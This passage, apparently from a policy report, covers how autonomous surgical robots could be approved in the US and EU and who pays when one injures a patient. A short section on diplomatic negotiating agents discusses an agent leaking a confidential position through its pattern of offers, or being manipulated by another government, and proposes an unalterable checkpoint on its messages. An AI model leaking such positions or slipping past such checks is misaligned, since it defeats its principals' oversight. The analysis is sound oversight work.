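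*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found a similar gap in European standards for industrial machinery, which made no provision for machine learning in safety functions. Those standards assign each function an integrity level and prescribe measures for that level. The paper proposes replacing such fixed rules with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is an argument that the chosen measures are enough for the machine in question.

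IEC TR 60601-4-1 is most useful for stating precisely what a robot may decide. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) applies the technical report's four functions to a proposed assistant. The robot would generate options, monitor the tissue and execute small movements, while the surgeon would select each task. The robot could select only among minor options within limits approved beforehand. Lee and colleagues criticise the technical report for focusing on technical measures and leaving out how surgeons and robots work together.

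### Which American route an autonomous robot would need

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes today's devices as "not actually" robots because surgeons directly control them. An autonomous machine would not fit that description. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also assumes human control, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI prescribing. It relies on a human to interpret the output and make the clinical decision. The paper adds that guidance from January 2026 makes clear that the FDA regulates autonomous agent software.

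The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. All 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed were in Class II, the moderate-risk class. Of these, 44 had entered the market through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo.

The comparison device in a 510(k), called the predicate, must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. If the duct robot's maker chose a surgeon-controlled robot as the predicate, the comparison ought to fail, because whether software can decide which tube to clip is a different question of safety. *Optimizing robotic cholecystectomy*, for example, describes 131 operations in which surgeons used a robotic clip applier on the same duct and artery, but the surgeons decided which tube to clip.

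Bone robots look like a better precedent. Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System* reproduces an FDA category for machines that plan and execute hip surgery "under user supervision". The FDA therefore already accepts, in Class II, a robot that cuts without anyone holding the tool. But the surgeon can approve the whole plan for a femur before the first cut, which is not possible with soft tissue that moves.

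The De Novo route is open only to devices of low to moderate risk. The FDA can attach special controls, which are conditions that every later device of the same kind must meet. For the duct robot, these could include clinical data, a surgeon's approval before every cut and training for the whole team. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* describes a miniature surgeon-controlled robot that was authorised by this route and has a mandatory training programme. Because a De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s, lenient conditions for the first autonomous robot would also make approval easier for later robots like it.

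Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, applies to high-risk (Class III) devices. The maker has to show with its own evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Khanna and colleagues suggest that robots with more autonomy should potentially go into this class. A duct robot that waits for a surgeon's approval could probably use De Novo. One that chooses the tube and cuts it without approval would probably need a PMA, since an irreversible cut that no one has reviewed is hard to classify as moderate risk.

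By either route, the maker would first need an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial of an unapproved device on patients. The FDA has insisted on these exemptions for studies of robotic surgery as a cancer treatment. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the agency wanted such trials to have safeguards such as stopping rules and periodic reports. A rule for the duct robot might halt the trial if any of the first 50 patients had a bile duct injury. A robot that injures 3% of patients would have a 78% chance of triggering that rule, while one that matched the surgeons' 0.3% rate would have a 14% chance.

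Learning agents have begun to reach this stage elsewhere in the operating room. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a registered randomised trial in which a reinforcement-learning agent sets doses of ciprofol, an anaesthetic, during surgical abortions, without an anaesthetist taking part in individual dosing decisions. Registration shows only that researchers planned the trial. A dose is also easier to correct than a cut because the drug wears off. For surgical robots, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review that found no human trials of reinforcement learning.

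FDA approval of a surgical robot might still not settle whether it may perform surgery. The FDA generally does not regulate the practice of medicine, and the most autonomous robots might count as practising it. Lee and colleagues therefore want medical societies to work with regulators and engineers on how to evaluate such machines. A bill in the US Congress would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Surgery would need an equally explicit rule, because a licensing board can question a surgeon about a bad decision and require retraining, but it has no procedure for doing so with software.

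### Changing the robot after approval

A maker will want to retrain a learned robot as recordings come in from hospitals. Ordinarily, any change that could significantly affect safety requires a new submission. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified changes in advance. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the plan into three parts. For the duct robot they might read as follows:

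1. The description of modifications states that the maker will retrain the duct-recognition software up to four times a year, using recordings from new hospitals.
2. The modification protocol requires each version to do at least as well as the last on recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data, and sets out how the maker will release it.
3. The impact assessment weighs better recognition of scarred ducts against the risk that recognition of ordinary ones gets worse, and explains how hospitals would return to the old version.

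The current FDA version, from August 2025, applies to all three marketing routes, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans under each. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that some modifications still require a new submission. A maker could improve the robot's recognition of ducts under its plan, but it would almost certainly have to make a new submission to the FDA before extending the robot's use to inflamed gallbladders or removing the requirement for a surgeon's approval.

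The law also requires a competitor that uses the robot as a predicate to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version the maker later changed under the plan. Without this rule, a series of changes that no regulator had examined one by one could become the baseline for the next robot.

Plans work better for perception than for movement. The maker can test duct recognition on recordings, but it needs new ones regularly because developers who repeatedly see results from the same test set will gradually tune the software to it. The Seoul team's simulations showed that recordings are a poor test of how a policy moves. A plan for retraining the movement policy would therefore have to test every update in simulated operations, and perhaps in animal ones, which removes much of the plan's benefit. The FDA's guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software applies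 changes automatically. That would be hard to defend in a surgical robot, since each hospital could have a different version with a different failure rate.

### The European rules in December 2026

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a surgical robot applies to a notified body instead of a central regulator like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If it issues a certificate, the maker can sell the robot throughout the EU.

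One EU classification rule seems to fit an autonomous robot closely. It puts a treatment device in Class III, the highest class, if the device has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. An automatic defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock. A robot that identifies a duct and then cuts it arguably works the same way. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, so the EU may already have a clearer answer than the United States about how much evidence such a robot would need.

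The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need review by a notified body. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of its data and keep logs. People who oversee the system must be able to stop it "in a safe state" and must know about automation bias. A single stop button would not be enough for a surgical robot, because the safe state differs from one step of an operation to the next.

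None of these high-risk duties applies to a surgical robot yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Freshfields confirms that the August 2028 group includes medical devices, whose original date was 2 August 2027.

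The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, without which makers could not easily show that they complied. The delay postpones the duties written specifically for AI, such as those on training data and automation bias, but the Medical Device Regulation still applies to surgical robots.

The Omnibus may also reduce those duties. The European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the deadline for these decisions as 2 August 2027. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Makers would then deal mostly with one set of rules, but patients would lose the protection of the AI Act's requirements on data and oversight unless device law adopted them.

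The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software whose sole purpose is automation or convenience no longer qualifies. A maker might argue that its clipping policy only automates a task. That argument looks weak, since the stated aim of the change is to keep systems that could harm people within the definition, but the wording gives it some support.

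### Testing in stages

Regulators decide what a maker may sell, but they do not give surgeons a complete method for introducing a new operation. An international group of surgeons and researchers published one in 2009, called IDEAL after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Later versions added a preclinical stage for devices. Applied to the duct robot, it would run roughly like this:

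| Stage | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Operate in simulators, on cadavers and on live animals |
| 1, idea | Treat the first few carefully chosen patients and report every case, including failures |
| 2a, development | Treat tens of patients while still improving the robot, and record each change and the reason for it |
| 2b, exploration | Treat hundreds of patients at several hospitals, agree on who is suitable, and measure how long staff take to learn |
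| 3, assessment | Compare the robot with surgeons, preferably in a randomised trial |
| 4, long-term study | Follow all patients in a register to find rare injuries and late effects |

The learned policies that operated on gallbladders and rabbits are still at stage 0. *The robotic PIANO* notes that IDEAL's version for surgical robots also emphasises staged development, comparison and long-term monitoring. IDEAL is voluntary, and its third stage is awkward for software because a randomised trial takes years and works best if the treatment doesn't change. The maker could stop updating the robot during the trial and accept that the results describe an old version, or agree in advance which changes it may make.

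*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), proposes sorting digital surgery into three risk tiers. Training simulators and basic planning software are low risk and would get a streamlined review. Live guidance and semi-autonomous instruments that need human oversight are moderate risk and would need clinical validation. High-risk products, which include autonomous systems and anything that "can independently initiate irreversible actions", would need a De Novo or PMA review and rigorous randomised trials.

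Independent, irreversible action is a good test because it depends on what the machine can do without permission. The draft does not apply it consistently. Its high-risk examples include MIRA and Versius, two robots that a surgeon controls, and an imaging device that assesses the edges of a breast tumour but does not cut. The draft also puts semi-autonomous systems in both the moderate and the high tier. A maker could not tell from this which tier covers a robot that cuts after a surgeon approves.

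Guzman and colleagues are more convincing on measurement. Regulators often have only technical benchmarks, such as how precisely an instrument moves, and these may not predict patients' outcomes well. A robot could place every clip within half a millimetre of its target and still cause more bile leaks than a surgeon. The draft proposes that surgical societies help choose clinically important measures. It also calls for continuous monitoring after sale, although co-author Daniel Hashimoto asks in a marginal comment whether that means constant or regular checks. If checks were quarterly, a robot could operate with a faulty update for almost three months before the next one.

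### Whether this regulation is too slow or too weak

Delay can injure patients too. If American surgeons remove 500,000 gallbladders a year and injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, they injure 1,500 patients. A robot with half that rate would prevent 750 injuries a year if every hospital used it. Lee and colleagues warn that PMA takes far more time and money than the Class II routes, which could shut out small companies and leave specialties with small markets underserved. Guzman and colleagues fear that, without change control plans, repeated reviews would delay improvements.

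The 750 injuries are an upper limit on the harm from a year's delay, because hospitals would adopt the robot gradually. Nobody would know that the robot had half the injury rate until a large trial had shown it, and much of the delay is the time that trial would take.

Critics who consider the approval system too weak can point to surgical robots, most of which reached the American market without clinical data. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which each device differs only a little from its predecessor but the last in the chain is far more complex than the first. They also found that companies marketed three robots as having AI features that the FDA's summaries did not mention.

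Regulators have even less control over how a device is used once it has been sold. The FDA cleared robots for operations such as hysterectomy based on 30 days of follow-up, and surgeons later used them for cancer, which the agency had not specifically authorised. Some limited reports then linked minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer, with or without a robot, to lower long-term survival, while others found no difference. The FDA's reports of malfunctions and injuries can't settle such questions because they contain duplicates, errors and gaps. A surgeon could likewise try the duct robot on an inflamed gallbladder that its maker had excluded. The robot's software should therefore prevent it from starting outside its operating domain, because a warning in the manual would not stop a determined user.

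The case that regulation is too weak has better support so far. It rests on the FDA's record with robots already in use. The complaint about PMA is largely a forecast, since few AI surgical tools have gone through that route. The complaint about slowness is stronger for updates, where a maker may have to wait for permission to fix a known fault. It would make sense to require more evidence before the first sale and less paperwork for later changes that a plan already covers. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) describes standardised evaluation as an urgent need. It predicts that autonomy will arrive first in work with predictable geometry, such as orthopaedics and needle placement, which would give regulators some practice before they had to judge a robot that cuts soft tissue.

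### Who could refuse a diplomatic agent

No equivalent of a notified body or the FDA has to approve a negotiating agent before a foreign ministry uses it. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. That exclusion would probably cover an agent for ceasefire talks. It might not cover an agent for talks on fishing quotas, but the Act's main duties would still not apply, because its list of high-risk uses does not include diplomacy. The list does include software that helps officials assess visa applications, so from December 2027 an embassy could face stricter rules for that software than for an agent that drafts treaties.

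American rules have a similar gap. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, to assess its effects and to stop using it if they could not comply. The memorandum exempted national security systems, which American law defines to include systems that handle information classified in the interest of "national defense or foreign policy". Governments often classify their negotiating positions, so the agents with the most sensitive mandates are the most likely to be exempt. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. It required risk assessments and testing for some uses but let each department's chief AI officer waive those requirements. A president can also replace such a framework without asking Congress.

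Several people inside a ministry could still refuse to approve the agent, including the minister and the official who decides which software may connect to classified networks. A legal adviser could object that the agent's messages might create obligations. In Britain, the most senior civil servant in a department can demand a written instruction from the minister before spending money on a scheme that looks improper or unworkable. These officials would judge secrecy, legality and cost, but none of them has the specific job of deciding whether the agent negotiates well enough. They also all work for the government that wants the deal, whereas the FDA's reviewers do not work for the company that makes the surgical robot.

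A ministry could write its own safety case, claiming, for example, that in quota talks with three named governments the agent will not send any offer outside its mandate or disclose any confidential position. The ministry could support the first part of this claim fairly well where the mandate sets numerical limits. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every external message through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot alter, and comparing each action with the original authorisation, since a summary passed between agents may distort it. The ministry could test that checkpoint thousands of times. The second part is harder to support, because an agent can reveal its position through a pattern of offers without stating it.

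There would be much less evidence for a claim that the agent will get a good deal, mainly expert reviews of transcripts and the agent's record of predicting the other side's moves. The most serious reason to doubt the claim would be the possibility that the other government had learned to manipulate the agent, and the ministry might have no evidence for or against this.

Someone outside the negotiating team would also need to look for flaws in the case. A parliamentary committee with security clearance or a national audit office could examine the agent in secret and report only whether it had passed. Other ministries would then learn nothing from its failures, whereas American hospitals and device makers can at least search a public database of reports on surgical robots.

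## Who pays when an autonomous system injures a patient

Suppose a regulator has approved the duct robot, and a hospital uses it on a woman with gallstones. The software labels her main bile duct as the cystic duct, the surgeon looks at the screen and approves the cut, and the robot cuts the wrong duct. She needs major repair surgery. Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should be responsible for a robot's error, and leave the question open. The company that developed the underlying AI model could also be held responsible.

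Her case would be harder if the label and the surgeon's approval had both been correct, but the scissors had then swung into the main duct within half a second. In this "stray cut", no human chose the movement that hurt her. American law varies by state, but in most states she would face roughly these problems with each defendant.

### The surgeon

In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same circumstances, and she will normally need another surgeon to testify about it. The injury alone seldom proves negligence, because even careful surgeons sometimes cut the main bile duct.

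If the robot mislabelled the duct, the patient's expert can use the recording to argue that the surgeon should have noticed the critical view was incomplete. The surgeon's expert can reply that the anatomy would have misled most surgeons. If the robot made a stray cut, the surgeon had no time to react, so the claim probably fails unless the surgeon should not have used the robot on this patient at all.

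Experts would also struggle to describe normal practice for supervising such a robot, because hospitals do not yet use any. A court might rely on the manufacturer's instructions instead. That gives the manufacturer a reason to write that the surgeon must check every movement and be ready to take over at any moment, even if nobody could do this reliably. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they had little control over.

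*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that the surgeon (or sometimes the anaesthetist) is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety, which makes surgeons the obvious people to sue. But the more the robot does alone, the less often the patient will be able to show that the surgeon did anything wrong.

### The hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. This does not help the patient if the surgeon was not negligent, or was an independent contractor, as many American surgeons are. The robot is not an employee, so the hospital is not automatically liable for the robot's mistakes as it would be for a nurse's.

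She can also claim that the hospital was careless, for instance in choosing who could supervise the robot. The Washington Supreme Court discussed a hospital's duty of care in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a case about a man injured during prostate surgery with the da Vinci robot. His hospital let surgeons use the robot alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with it until they have done 150 to 250 operations. Even the strictest of the three hospitals required less than 3% of that experience.

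A patient injured by the duct robot might show that the hospital trained its supervisors poorly, ignored earlier near misses or failed to install an update. She would then have to prove that avoiding that failure would have prevented her injury. That argument is plausible for the mislabelled duct, since a better-trained surgeon might have asked for an X-ray. It is much less plausible for the stray cut, which no training would have enabled the surgeon to stop.

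### The manufacturer

A product liability claim requires a defect, but not always proof that the manufacturer was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design, for example because of a loose joint. This category hardly applies to learned software, since every robot runs an identical copy and the copy that cut the wrong duct matched the intended design.

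In many states, a patient who claims a design defect must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. This would be very hard with a neural network, because her expert would have to say how the manufacturer should have trained it differently, and that change might have caused errors in other patients. She would do better to criticise the safeguards around the network. A jury can understand that the manufacturer could have required an X-ray before the cut, or added a separate program to stop the scissors if they left a marked area. American courts can order the manufacturer to hand over its logs, but hiring engineers to interpret them may cost more than a modest claim is worth.

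A robot's good average record could make it harder for an injured patient to get compensation. Imagine that surgeons injure 300 in every 100,000 patients and that a quarter of the injured can prove negligence, so 75 receive compensation. A robot that injures only 200 is safer, and its manufacturer will argue that a machine safer than surgeons cannot be defective. If courts agree and the supervisors did nothing wrong, none of the 200 injured patients will be compensated.

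### Whom the manufacturer must warn

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is expected to explain the risks. In *Taylor*, the court considered whether a manufacturer that had warned the surgeon also had to warn the hospital.

Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Fred Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, his surgeon did not tilt him steeply. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised prostate operation with the robot. Taylor's rectum was torn, he became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

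The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. Intuitive's expert testified that the surgeon had been negligent, and the jury found that Intuitive had given the surgeon adequate warnings. The Washington Supreme Court overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial. Owens wrote that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital as the buyer, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot. The court also held manufacturers strictly liable for inadequate warnings, so a patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

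A dissenting judge objected that Taylor could not recover damages for breach of a duty that Intuitive owed to someone else. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) adds that the majority never explained how warning the hospital could realistically have helped him. The majority did suggest that a hospital that knew the risks could have set stricter rules for its surgeons, but Taylor's side would still have had to show that stricter rules would have changed the outcome. Morrison Foerster's *Expanding duties, eroding protections*, a law firm's commentary, calls the ruling an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

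The court's reasoning would apply more strongly to an autonomous robot than it did to the da Vinci. The hospital would install the updates, choose the supervisors and decide how many robots each could watch, so it would need to know, for example, that the software often mislabels scarred ducts. But the manufacturer would have to warn only of weaknesses it had found or should have found. The court also allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence had relieved Intuitive of liability. The duct robot's manufacturer would surely make the same argument about the surgeon who approved the cut.

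### Why the most strictly approved devices can leave patients with fewer claims

A 1976 federal law prevents states from setting medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. This rule, called pre-emption, can block a patient's claim because a jury verdict that a design was unsafe works much like a state safety requirement.

Whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over a failed pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA had found the device equivalent to an older one but had not required a particular design. The Court noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval (PMA).

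*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval (PMA) that burst in a man's artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label, in a type of artery the label advised against. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred his main claims, because the FDA had approved that specific design and label and the manufacturer could not change them without permission. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which allege that the manufacturer broke a federal rule.

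The law on pre-emption is less settled for De Novo devices, which would probably include a duct robot that waits for the surgeon's approval. If the robot cut without approval and so needed a PMA, pre-emption would bar most of the patient's claims about its design and warnings. She could still sue the manufacturer if, for example, it had released an update without running the tests in its change control plan. But if the manufacturer had followed every rule, she would be left to sue the surgeon and the hospital, who are hardest to blame when the robot acts alone.

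Supporters of pre-emption argue that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device harmed. This is a good reason not to let 50 states set different design standards, but a weaker reason to leave injured patients without compensation, especially for failures too rare for the FDA to have seen.

### The model developer

The robot's manufacturer may have started with another company's general model, as the Seoul team did when it adapted GR00T-H in its simulations. To win against the general model's developer, the patient must prove that the model was defective and that the defect, rather than the manufacturer's later training, caused the wrong cut.

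American courts disagree on whether software alone counts as a product. Even if it does, the supplier of a general-purpose component is usually not liable for a dangerous product that another company builds with it, unless the component was defective or the supplier helped substantially with the product's design. The patient's expert might run the original and adapted models on recordings of her operation to see whether both mislabel the duct. If only the adapted model does, the developer will blame the manufacturer. If both do, the developer can still say that it never offered the model for cutting ducts.

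### California's ban on blaming the machine

A California law, AB 316, prevents any of these defendants from escaping liability by blaming the robot's autonomy. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

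The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It mentions a failed attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot wrongly promised him a discount.

Business groups feared that AB 316 would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants argue about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The duct robot's manufacturer could still argue that no reasonable test would have predicted the stray cut, which comes close to the argument that the law forbids. Although the law rules out a bad excuse, it does little to help the patient prove her case. She must still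 show negligence or a defect, and a state law cannot override federal pre-emption.

### How the new European rules ease proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives the patient more help. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Older products remain under the previous rules, so the new rules may not apply to the robots that injure patients in the next few years.

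The directive treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
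- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

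The last rule could matter most for an opaque system. Mondaq's *Defective by design* cites an innovative medical device and machine learning as things that might make proof excessively difficult, and the duct robot involves both. The patient has to argue that she faces such difficulties but does not have to prove it. According to DataGuidance, she also does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics.

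The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It could try to show that her anatomy caused the cut and that even a safe robot would have injured her. It could also argue that a wrong cut is a known risk of the operation, not an "obvious malfunction". That argument looks weaker for the stray cut, since patients do not expect scissors to stray from the tube the surgeon approved.

The directive differs from American law most clearly where the surgeon shares the blame. If a defect and another person's mistake both caused the injury, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer would still have to pay her even if the surgeon had approved the wrong duct, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital. It also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes her.

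A company that supplied a defective model as a component is liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, unless the defect came from the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it built a system for its own use, or if it substantially modified a robot outside the original manufacturer's control. Retraining the robot on data from the hospital's own patients might count as a substantial modification.

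Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if they prove that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it was caused by software or updates that remain under their control. They may still have a "development risk" defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts might reject this defence for a failure that occurs once in 5,000 operations, because methods for finding it already exist, such as larger trials and simulations. It is not clear that the cost of using those methods would be an excuse.

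### Which countries have adopted the rules

An EU directive applies in disputes between patients and companies only once national legislation implements it, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

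Germany has since finished too, publishing its new law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers and safety authorities, to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it. Sweden will be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a law that would apply from 1 January 2027.

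If a state misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts would apply the old national law and interpret it as closely to the directive as the law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that are keeping the development risk defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose wording that might make it easier for claimants to show that proving their case is excessively difficult.

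In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the commission's final report, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not make a surgeon or hospital liable merely for using a defective robot. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against surgeons and hospitals. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

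Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive a proposed AI liability law. Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it does not give injured patients a right to compensation.

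Italy has filled part of the gap. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that covers claims for harm caused by the use of AI, including fault-based claims. Courts can order disclosure of system logs and information about human oversight. If the defendant breached the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. A certificate of conformity does not by itself protect the defendant.

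For surgical robots, the presumption will have little effect at first. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so a hospital or manufacturer will have few relevant duties to breach before then. The disclosure rules could help a patient sooner.

### Five ways to compensate patients

Several proposals would reduce how much the patient has to prove. They can be compared by whether patients get paid, whether the people who could prevent injuries have a reason to, and how much each proposal would cost.

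| Proposal | Compensation | Deterrence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer pays for any injury the robot causes, with or without a defect | The patient must prove only that the robot caused the injury | Strong for software; weaker for patient selection and dissection, which surgeons control | Robots cost more, and small manufacturers may leave the market |
| Hospital pays, whichever person or machine on its premises made the mistake | The patient has one defendant | Strong for training and purchasing; affects software only through contracts | Hospitals bear the risk of faults they cannot inspect |
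| No-fault fund | Wide and fairly quick, though payments may be lower | Weak if every hospital or manufacturer pays the same levy | Low legal costs per claim, but many more claims |
| Compulsory insurance | Money is available, but the patient may still have to prove liability | Depends on whether premiums follow the safety record | High premiums while insurers have little data |
| A company named in advance, with an insurer that pays first | The patient does not wait while companies argue over blame | Strong if the insurer can recover the money and a regulator can suspend the robot | Needs a regulator, reliable logs and insurance |

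Who pays for injuries affects how much a manufacturer gains by preventing them. Suppose that a robot injures 0.2% of patients and that each injury costs $400,000 in care and lost income. Full compensation would then cost $800 per operation. If the manufacturer had to pay it, halving the injury rate would save the company $400 per operation, giving it a strong reason to improve the software. If a no-fault fund with a flat levy paid instead, the fund would save the $400 and the manufacturer would gain almost none of it. The fund could restore the incentive by charging more for robots that injure more patients.

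Lawsuits add a lot to the cost of compensation. In a 2006 study of American malpractice claims, Studdert and colleagues found that administrative expenses, mostly legal, came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. At that rate, the $800 would become about $1,230, compared with $880 for a fund with 10% overheads. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for injuries from medical treatment since the 1970s, and patients there generally cannot sue for compensation for the same injury. Sweden's patient insurance pays for many avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. Both schemes suit the stray cut well, because the patient does not have to find out why the scissors moved.

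Making the manufacturer pay for every injury would be less appropriate when the user created most of the risk. In *Taylor*, the surgeon operated despite three warnings, and holding only Intuitive liable would not have made him more careful. It might, however, have encouraged Intuitive to design the robot so that it would not start on unsuitable patients. Surgeons could remain liable for their own negligence under any of these proposals except a fund that replaces lawsuits.

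Holding the hospital liable has the opposite weakness, because a hospital can train supervisors and refuse to buy a robot with a poor record, but it cannot correct a fault in the software. A large hospital group could demand that the manufacturer reimburse it for injuries the software causes, while a small rural hospital might have to accept whatever contract it was offered.

Insurance and funds also protect patients if a manufacturer goes bankrupt. A start-up that makes one robot may be unable to compensate dozens of people injured by a faulty update. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to have financial cover in proportion to their device's risk and their own size. The Product Liability Directive lets states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has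 made a non-binding request for the government to consider a privately funded compensation scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

### The British model for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility for a self-driving car before a crash happens. Each car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. If the car signals that person to take over, it must allow enough time to do so, and the immunity ends when that time is up.

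The main rules on compensation are in an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to sue a software company or explain how the car's neural network works.

A surgical version would hold the manufacturer responsible for every movement the robot makes on its own. The surgeon would stay responsible for choosing the patient, exposing the ducts and confirming the critical view. An insurer would first compensate the woman whose duct was cut, then use the robot's logs to decide whether to recover the money from the manufacturer, the surgeon or the hospital.

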